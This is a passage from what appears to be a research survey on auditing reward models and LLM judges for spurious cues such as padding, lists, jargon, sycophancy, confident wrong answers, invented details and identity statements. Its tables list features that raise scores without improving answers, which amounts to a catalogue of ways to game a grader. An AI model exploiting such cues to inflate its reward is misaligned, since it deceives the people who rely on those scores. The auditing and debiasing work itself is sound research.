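Some models react to almost any edit, however clean, so an auditor needs a control edit, such as the matched paraphrases from the previous section. A simpler control inserts neutral text. Suppose that beginning an answer with "As a doctor, I'd say" raises its score by 0.5, and beginning it with "As it happens, I'd say" raises it by 0.4. Only 0.1 of the 0.5 increase can be due to the claimed profession.

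Yang and colleagues put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of medical questions. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds a random, meaningless username after the instruction to a language model to test whether reward models are robust to noise. The same insertion could serve as a control for an edit that adds a meaningful name.

A short neutral sentence is too weak a control for a large edit. Yang and colleagues made patients' descriptions more expressive by adding exclamations and words such as "really". These edits changed a small model's answers about whether patients could manage at home more often than inserting a neutral sentence did, by 26 percentage points. The difference shrank to 17 points when the control was a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. For a larger model, it shrank from 10 points to 2 and was no longer statistically significant.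 The researchers matched the size of the edits by giving the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target.

Text that looks neutral can also influence a model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of texts from the same language model. The labels shifted the verdicts of three LLM judges towards one side by 0.42 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no effect. A different prompting method reduced the shift to 0.01 or less. To test whether a judge favours text labelled "human", an auditor should therefore compare that label with a meaningless one as well as with no label.

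An LLM judge may also give different answers when it sees the same input twice. Huang and colleagues measured this by repeating queries and making sham edits with the cue's strength set to zero. Sham edits moved Gemini 3.5's ratings by about 1.5 to 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. Naming the model that had supposedly edited the photo moved them by the same amount, so the name had no detectable effect. On Kimi K2.5, a small sticker moved the instruction-following rating by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 for a sham edit.

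These figures ignore the direction of each change, so random increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling, which makes the sham edits essential. Showing that an edit causes more change than repeating the same query isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the change wasn't clearly larger than the change from a matched paraphrase.

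Without a control, even a perfectly consistent result is hard to interpret. In *What to Edit Next* (2026), a reward model that predicts clicks compared ten pairs of short suggestions and scored the longer version higher every time, although it added only inessential words. This is unlikely to be chance, but the scores might reflect something about the rewrites other than length. When the researchers trained a language model on the reward model's scores, the average length of its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters, which is further evidence of a length preference.

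A strict control could also hide real effects, so an auditor should check that the whole test can detect them. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than a paraphrase did. They then made the patient one year older, which shouldn't matter to that question. This edit had no significant effect on the larger model and only a borderline effect on one of five measures for the smaller one.

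Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 classifiers of simulated data, for which they could calculate the right answer. Their audit flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers, but also 22.0% of the nearly unbiased ones. Some of these did depend slightly on the attribute, so not all were false alarms. Still, the rate is well above the 5% that their significance threshold would allow for completely unbiased classifiers.

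### Cues that stay hidden

An edit can pass all these checks and still show only a minor cue. Bender and colleagues tested for this with synthetic images of a square on a plain background. The task was to classify the square's brightness, but in training the background's brightness was correlated with it, and the classifier learned to rely mainly on the background. A good editing method should therefore change the background:

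dominant rate = share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature / share of images in which that feature outweighs its competitor

A score near 100% means that the edits show the dominant feature as often as they should. The score is a ratio, so it can exceed 100%. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37% and FastDiME 7%. DiME scored zero, so an auditor would not have discovered the shortcut from its images.

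The dominant rate requires knowing what the classifier relies on, so it works only in tests with known features. On a real classifier, an auditor can make two counterfactuals of the same image and compare the changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, across the list of features:

diversity = 1 − cosine similarity of Δ₁ and Δ₂

Diversity is 0 if both edits change the same features in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no changes in common. For the ResNet-18 trained on tagged photos, SCE scored 31% and the other methods scored less than 2%, because running them again mostly produced the same edit. High diversity doesn't prove that both edits show real cues, so each edit still has to pass the other checks.

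To find out which parts of SCE matter, Bender and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test with the squares:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 88.8% | 74.8% |
| No limits on the size of the edit | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 61.7% | 6.5% |
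| No smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 37.0% |
| No lock on earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 7.4% |

Without limits on the size of the edit (RePaint and a distance penalty), SCE still flipped every verdict, and nearly all the flips held on the copy. An auditor looking only at those two figures would not have noticed that the edits now usually missed the dominant cue. Removing the lock mainly reduced diversity. The version without smoothing flipped so few verdicts that its other scores, including its perfect sparsity, mean little. Bender and colleagues ran this comparison only on the squares, so the parts may contribute differently on real photos.

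### A procedure, and what it can miss

The cheap checks should come first, because they remove bad edits before the auditor pays for the rest:

1. Define the cue, and decide whether the edit should leave the right answer unchanged.
2. Confirm that the cue is present in one version and absent from the other, and discard the pairs that fail.
3. Look for other changes with a list of features or a rubric, using a model that didn't make the edits. Have people inspect a sample, including experts if the subject requires them.
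4. Put generator traces on both sides by reconstructing the original image or rewriting the text twice. For images, also train a network to tell real from edited ones.
5. Score the test edits alongside control edits of the same size. If the model's answers vary between runs, repeat the original queries too.
6. Repeat the test with another rewriter for text, or run the flipped images through a copy of the classifier.
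7. Search again with the first cue locked, in case it hides another.
8. Run the whole procedure on a model with a planted cue to see whether it finds the cue.

Some errors would pass every step. Planting a cue that the generator can draw won't reveal which other cues it can't draw. Language models may also share a habit that none of them flags. If every rewriter makes an answer sound more confident when it adds a citation, and the grader treats that tone as part of citing a source, the auditor will attribute the effect of confidence to the citation. Rewriting twice won't help, because each rewrite adds or removes the confident tone along with the citation.

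The description of the cue can also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a brief quotation attributed to a named official to answers about events that never happened. The rewriters added it successfully in 98.4% of cases. But when Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general, the reward model favoured those too. An auditor who trusted the original description might have removed the reward model's preference for fake quotations but not for other fabrications.

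## Can an audit find cues that nobody thought to test?

An audit that starts from a fixed list of attributes can only find cues that somebody already suspects. Wang and colleagues have a language model propose the cues instead. Their method tests each proposal on the reward model and refines the most promising ones over several rounds. They tried it on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They found, among other things, that this model often scores an answer higher when three spaces separate the words instead of one.

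### Two measurements for each attribute

A reward model should favour some attributes, such as accuracy, so the search has to separate these preferences from faulty ones. Wang and colleagues therefore measure each attribute A in two ways, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they have A. One measurement, the reward model's bias strength R(A), is the average treatment effect of A on the model's scores.

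The second measurement comes from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge only picks the better of two answers, so its bias strength is a win rate:

J(A) = E[1 if the judge prefers the answer with A, 0.5 for a tie, 0 otherwise]

An attribute A counts as a bias if adding it raises the score (R(A) > 0) but makes the answer worse according to the judge (J(A) < 0.5).

Both averages cover prompts on a single topic, because a preference may exist only for one kind of request. When Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting habits on a broad mix of 512 prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Wang and colleagues came up with 20 topics, from Python debugging to dream interpretation, and had language models write the prompts for each, so the prompts may differ from what real users ask.

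### The search, step by step

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts. The reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that separate high from low. The scores it sees are reversed, so that it looks for bad features in the answers that the reward model actually scored highest. The instructions don't mention reward model biases, since the language model might then just list the well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps about 64.
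3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions, on 16 or 32 prompts per round.
4. The search drops attributes with a low R(A) or a high J(A). From the rest it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the attributes that no other attribute beats on both measurements.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the variations compete with the originals in the next round. After five rounds, ten attributes remain.
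6. Three rewriters from different companies add these attributes to answers to new prompts. An attribute passes if both biases are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and anything that people wouldn't consider undesirable.

The new prompts are necessary because the search tries 320 attributes per topic, and some will raise the score by chance. On new prompts, the correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover the few attributes that reach validation.

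Wang and colleagues also compared the five-round search with a three-round search that used more variations, and with a single round of 320 proposals. On the six topics where the search found anything, five rounds gave the best results, followed by three rounds and then one. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

### Ten biases in a leading reward model

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested them on another set of unseen prompts, requiring a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the rewriters.

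| Topic | Added attribute | Change in score | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, with no source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The AI's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| The AI's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
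| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for staying vigilant | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
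| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

The last of these is a safety problem. In one pair, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert and the original answer refuses. The rewrite also refuses, but then lists nervous behaviour and mismatched identification as common mistakes. Additions of this kind raised the score on average. Other entries are more debatable. Some readers might welcome explanations in brackets, for example.

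The seven failures point to a weakness in the search. Long bullet points in answers about TikTok videos raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but only by 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates. Because the search used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter, it selected attributes that had large effects with that model's way of editing. Using different rewriters in different rounds would reduce this problem.

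### From typos to triple spaces

The triple spaces show how the search can reach a cue that appears in none of the sampled answers. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to a proposal about spelling, and the variations moved on from there:

| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
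| 2 | Wider gaps than normal | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes lowered the score, so they weren't biases. They stayed in the search because the filters always keep at least 30% of the attributes, and these two were probably near the Pareto frontier because of their very low win rates. A stricter search would have dropped them and would not have reached the spaces.

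The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.37 in conversations about conspiracy theories and lowered them by 3.68 in workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive in 11 of the 20 topics, clearly negative in seven and close to zero in two. The average across all 20 is only about +0.07, so an audit on an even mix of topics would probably have missed this cue.

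The reward model also gave higher scores to invented details in general, not just quotations from officials. Adding specific false details about a fictitious event raised the score by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as the quotations did, while the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that such preferences help explain why language models become more convincing when developers train them on human feedback.

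### What the proposals leave out

To estimate how many biases the first proposals miss, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. A single reward model played both roles. Whenever an answer had the attribute, they added a bonus b to its score in one role and subtracted b in the other:

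score as reward model = r + b + noise
score as judge = r − b + noise

The random noise stands for everything else that affects the two scores. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

It often did so for the "Sure" opening even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that it proposes features that merely stand out in the answers as well as features that separate high scores from low ones, so the later tests are necessary.

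How common the attribute was mattered more. The language model found it most often when many answers had it and many didn't, and tended to miss it when it was rare in the samples or nearly every answer shared it. Each result rests on only ten attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. But it may have missed a bias involving a habit that all six language models share, because the samples would contain no answers without that habit. The later rounds can find rare attributes, as they did with the triple spaces, but the test with planted biases covered only the first proposals.

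Cues to test can also come from the preference data. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled data for features that separate chosen from rejected answers, and then checks them. Nobody specified which features to look for in a run on the six parts of RewardBench 2. In one part, nine of the ten strongest features concerned something other than word choice, mainly length and formatting. In the maths part, an instructive opening phrase was a stronger sign of the chosen answer than correctness was, and in the factuality part, section headers were. The run involved no reward model, so it shows which shortcuts would earn a high score on the benchmark, but not whether a given model uses them. An auditor could test that with counterfactual pairs.

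### Reliance on one judge

The search keeps a cue only if the reward model and the judge disagree about it. If the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also favours confident wording, for example, the search will discard that cue however much it raises the score. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because readers can see that the altered answers are worse. That is reasonable support for the biases they found, but readers can't check biases that the search discarded because the judge shared them.

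LLM judges have blind spots. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes BiasScope, a method that automatically finds unknown biases in these judges. Even powerful models made errors more than half the time on JudgeBench-Pro, a test designed to provoke such biases. Error rates should be lower on ordinary comparisons, but a cue that misleads the reward model may well mislead the judge too.

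The judge's verdicts also varied with the rewriter. Claude Haiku's rewrites had the highest win rate for 11 of the 17 candidates. The judge may favour text from a related model, or Claude Haiku may have damaged the answers less. A second judge from another company would help to show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues used only one judge and one reward model because calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main expense.

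Another problem is that the condition J(A) < 0.5 excludes cues that are irrelevant but harmless. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9 with every rewriter. The judge's win rate for the phrase was exactly 50%, so it didn't count as a bias. But the phrase is a spurious cue because it has no bearing on whether the code works, and training on these scores would reward a language model for adding it everywhere. An auditor who wants to catch such cues should also keep attributes with a win rate close to 50%.

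An audit doesn't need a judge if its questions have known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, mainly on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the researchers can relate a bias directly to accuracy. This wouldn't work for the political opinions and conspiracy theories that produced half of the ten biases above.

### Training a model to name the cue

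The search describes a reward model's general habits on a topic. RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, starts from single comparisons. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and name the behaviours that made the reward model score one above the other. Training has two stages:

1. GPT-4o writes claims about 4,825 scored pairs, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The explainer learns to imitate them.
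2. The explainer produces several claims for each of 4,000 pairs. For each claim, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first score rises and the second falls, the claim passes. The explainer then trains on passing and failing claims with direct preference optimisation, which makes the passing ones more likely and the failing ones less likely.

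Once trained, the explainer can explain a new pair without any rewriting. The two stages take about three and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the rewrites, but each reward model needs its own explainer.

He and colleagues evaluated three claims for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the results for the reward model FsfairX. For the first row, GPT-4o chose the claims from Jiang and colleagues' 15 fixed attributes. The last column shows how often a language model could pick the higher-scoring answer from only the claim and the two answers.

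| Source of the claims | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Identified the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Explainer after stage 1 | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Explainer after stage 2 | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

The improvement came from the second stage, since imitation alone left the explainer slightly behind GPT-4o. The best explainers passed both tests 41% of the time on a second reward model and 45% on a third. Three training runs with different random seeds gave almost the same results.

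The last two columns show why claims need testing. After stage 2, 92% of claims correctly described how the winning answer differed from the losing one, but only 48% passed both tests. The claims that failed may sound just as convincing, so a developer can't tell from the text alone which ones to trust.

A claim can fail even if it is true. The rewriter may have made too weak an edit, or the behaviour may matter in one answer but not the other. Some claims probably failed before any scoring, because the procedure rejects behaviours that are equally present in both answers. A false claim can also pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of the claims would pass both tests.

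An edit can also change more than the claim describes. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring answer rambled and suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and the claim about answering directly passed. But the addition also supplied the correct answer, and the reward model may have responded to that. An auditor should therefore treat the explainer's output as hypotheses and test the important ones on many answers.

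### Retraining on the discovered cues

He and colleagues used the claims to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B. They took 50 pairs and kept a claim only if it passed both tests and people had preferred the other answer. This replaces the LLM judge with human labels, but people may have rejected the answer for reasons unrelated to the claim. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining claims into six cues: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of the edits were tiny, and the example for decisive wording only changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

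They repeated the process for two other reward models and retrained all three. GPT-4o added the discovered cues only to the rejected answers in existing preference data. In a separate request, GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better and that only the rejected one had the cue. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per model, which He and colleagues mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

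Any additional training might improve a reward model, so the comparison includes a control version trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to misleading cues, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
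| FsfairX | Control | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Control | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Targeted | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Control | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Targeted | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary data alone, produced 4.6 of FsfairX's 7.6-point gain and 6.0 of RM-Mistral-7B's 8.5-point gain. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points beyond the control for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. For Skywork, they beat the control by less than half a point on both benchmarks, which is too small to mean much. General ability changed little, though RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points. Since the benchmarks cover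 many kinds of misleading cue, these scores don't show how much each discovered cue still affects the models.

### Letting the reward model steer the search

Pathmanathan and Huang look for wrongly scored answers without describing any cue. To find a good answer with a low score, they use a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the five most likely next tokens, has the reward model score the unfinished answer with each one, and favours the token that gives the lowest score. It also gives weight to how likely each token is, which keeps the text readable.

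To find a bad answer with a high score, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences, and choose the token that maximises

r(x, answer so far plus token) + α · log P(token)

where P is the language model's probability for the token and α sets the weight of readability. Reward models are built to score finished answers, so the scores along the way are only a rough guide.

This search found more failures among preferred answers than random changes or rewriting by attribute did. It was less thorough with rejected answers. It found more failures among them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became harder to read.

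The method's main drawback, which Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge, is that it finds failures without explaining them. For a prompt about how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, the search produced a refusal with erratic capital letters ("CybeaR AttaCK"). It scored −1.2, while a dataset answer that explained how to manipulate the market scored 2.1. Pathmanathan and Huang list the refusal as a case of capitalised harmful words, but it also contains misspellings and broken grammar, and any of these could have lowered the score. An auditor would have to change them one at a time to find out which did.

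The method also needs more access than the others. The auditor must be able to score unfinished answers, and a 200-token answer takes 1,000 scorings. Wang and colleagues' method needs only the scores of complete answers. An auditor could combine the two approaches by adding answers found by steering to the samples from which a language model proposes attributes. That would give the model examples of features that ordinary answers rarely contain, which it tends to miss.

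## Which spurious cues have been found in reward models?

The search by Wang and colleagues found oddities such as triple spaces and invented details, but most of the spurious cues documented in reward models involve length, formatting, tone or hints about who wrote a text. Controlled edits have confirmed many of these. The evidence for others is only a correlation between the feature and the score, and the two kinds of evidence can point in opposite directions.

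### Length, lists, jargon, agreement and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features common in AI-written text, with 100 questions for each. They tested length, list formatting and jargon with short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The questions for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The questions for vagueness were mostly about language-processing research, where a reader needs specifics.

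GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to remove it, as in RATE. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the two rewrites. Three people also voted on each pair. The last two columns of the table show what changed after the researchers retrained the models.

| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it | Change in the models' rate after retraining | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
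|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 points | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models' strongest preference is for lists, which is also the preference people share most. The models disagreed with the majority of voters on only 12.6% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Without the human votes, an auditor could miss the bias toward jargon. The models chose the jargon-filled version 47.5% of the time, which looks neutral, but people chose it less than half as often.

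The votes are less reliable for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties. The score was 71.9% for length, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote, and 85.7% for vagueness, so more than half did. However, the researchers cast the vagueness votes themselves because the questions required expertise.

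The reward models' strong preference for lists may also partly explain why they preferred vague answers. In the example printed in the paper, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of short labelled points.

Given the same pairs, three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. An auditor who relied on one of these judges would probably conclude that flattery improves an answer.

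Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These are correlations, and the one for jargon is weak. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models seem to have exaggerated slight regularities in the data.

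The retraining was meant to break those regularities. As in the retraining by He and colleagues, GPT-4o added the feature only to rejected answers, but here it used pairs where neither answer already had it. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the intervals in the table exclude zero only for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. The models hadn't favoured those features more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference for long answers to 45.2%, for jargon to about 23% and for vagueness to 38.5%, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

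### Bold text, emojis and links

Formatting is easier to isolate than tone because it can be removed without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and deleted it, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows how often four of the tested models preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half.

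| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

When the edit removed emojis, FsfairX scored the edited version higher 85% of the time, so the deletions can't have damaged the answers much in general. Links are a possible exception, because deleting one may also delete information. As with length, a high win rate doesn't mean that the effect on the score is large.

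OffsetBias, the debiased successor of FsfairX, has a weaker preference for bold text but a stronger one for lists. This may be the problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes, in which correcting for one cue increases reliance on another.

People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found that the winning answers were longer and more often used bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. They found no such preference for emojis or links, which GPT-4 favoured. The voters compared answers from different models, so this evidence is only correlational. The controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues also support the conclusion that people prefer lists.

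### Old biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* tested whether such biases persist in four recent reward models with high benchmark scores and an older one based on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems. A small Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, then padded the correct one from about 170 words to about 480. A reward model succeeded if it scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The table gives the reward models' success rates, along with results for two other biases.

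| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 58% |
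| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. It appeared to do well on the padded solutions only because it favoured longer text. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and often scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty on long solutions may instead come from mistakes or clutter added by the model that padded them.

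A correlation would have missed this reversal. In RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Longer answers in that benchmark presumably also tend to be better, the same confound that led Reber and colleagues to lower their estimates of length bias.

To test hedging (fifth column), the researchers replaced "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. Favouring directness is reasonable when the answer is right, but the models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones. On maths questions, Skywork-V2-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. Training on such scores would teach a language model to sound certain when it is wrong.

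To test for sycophancy, the researchers edited the prompt so that the user added "I think the answer is ..." and named a wrong option. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so it should never have agreed with the user. Agreement rates ranged from 24% to 63% across models. DeBERTa agreed with the user about as often when the suggestion was correct (60%), so it may simply have been unreliable. The others agreed far more often with correct suggestions (84% to nearly 100%), which suggests that both the user's opinion and the right answer affected their scores.

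This measures something different from the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which the sycophantic answers validated the user's views and mirrored their language. A reward model could show no preference for flattery and still favor answers that yield to the user on facts.

The order of options in a question also affected accuracy. When the question listed several possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On the BigBench benchmark, the difference was zero. The newer models tended to do better when the correct option came first, and DeBERTa when it came last.

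The evidence for the last bias, a preference for the style of particular language models, is correlational. The researchers used ten language models to score how predictable each of 4,800 answers was, then compared each model's score with the median of the others. An answer that is unusually predictable for one model probably resembles that model's own writing. The correlation between this relative predictability and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Nobody rewrote answers in another model's style, so differences in content could explain the correlation.

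### Subtracting a bias from the internal state

*One Bias After Another* also proposes a correction that needs no retraining. It changes h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers average h over texts that have a feature, such as padding, and over matched texts that lack it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

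h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part entirely. If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the score changes by −α · (p · h) · (w · p). The correction therefore changes the score most for texts that strongly show the feature, and has no effect if the score doesn't depend on that direction.

As the table shows, the correction recovered much of the accuracy that three of the newer models had lost on padded solutions. Skywork-V2-8B improved by only two points. DeBERTa had appeared to do well, but after the correction it was slightly below chance. The average penalty for hedging shrank to less than two points in every newer model. Position bias was harder to correct, and Skywork-V2-8B's gap on maths fell only from 24 points to 19.

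The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, although AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, which is closer to how developers use the scores. On this test, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The strength of the correction needs tuning for each model. In another test, the reward models chose between answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B. The same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B, whose preference for confident labels had contained useful information.

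The method did not work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, or caused other problems, because the same direction represented both kinds of agreement. The researchers argue that a single direction can't fix the preference for particular models' styles either.

### Statements of identity

Some cues concern the people in a conversation. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of answers. They trained their own reward models, starting from seven language models. Some of the training data came from Reddit posts and comments, where upvotes determined the preferred comment, and some came from Anthropic's HH collection, whose answers come from language models. Unlike most reward models, theirs took both answers as input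 together.

One reward model, Llama 2 7B trained on a legal advice forum, was tested on pairs of identical answers that differed only in an added opening sentence. The copy that began "I am a woman." scored higher than the copy that began "I am a man." 90% of the time. The copy that began "I am black." scored higher than the copy that began "I am white." 79% of the time.

To test whether this preference could outweigh quality, they added the statements to pairs of better and worse comments. Without the statements, the model chose the better comment 79% of the time. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the better comment had "I am a man." and the worse one had "I am a woman." It fell by 18 points when the worse comment had "I am a woman." and the better one had no statement. The larger drop is harder to interpret, because any personal remark might have raised the score. A neutral opening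 such as "I am a reader." would have served as a control.

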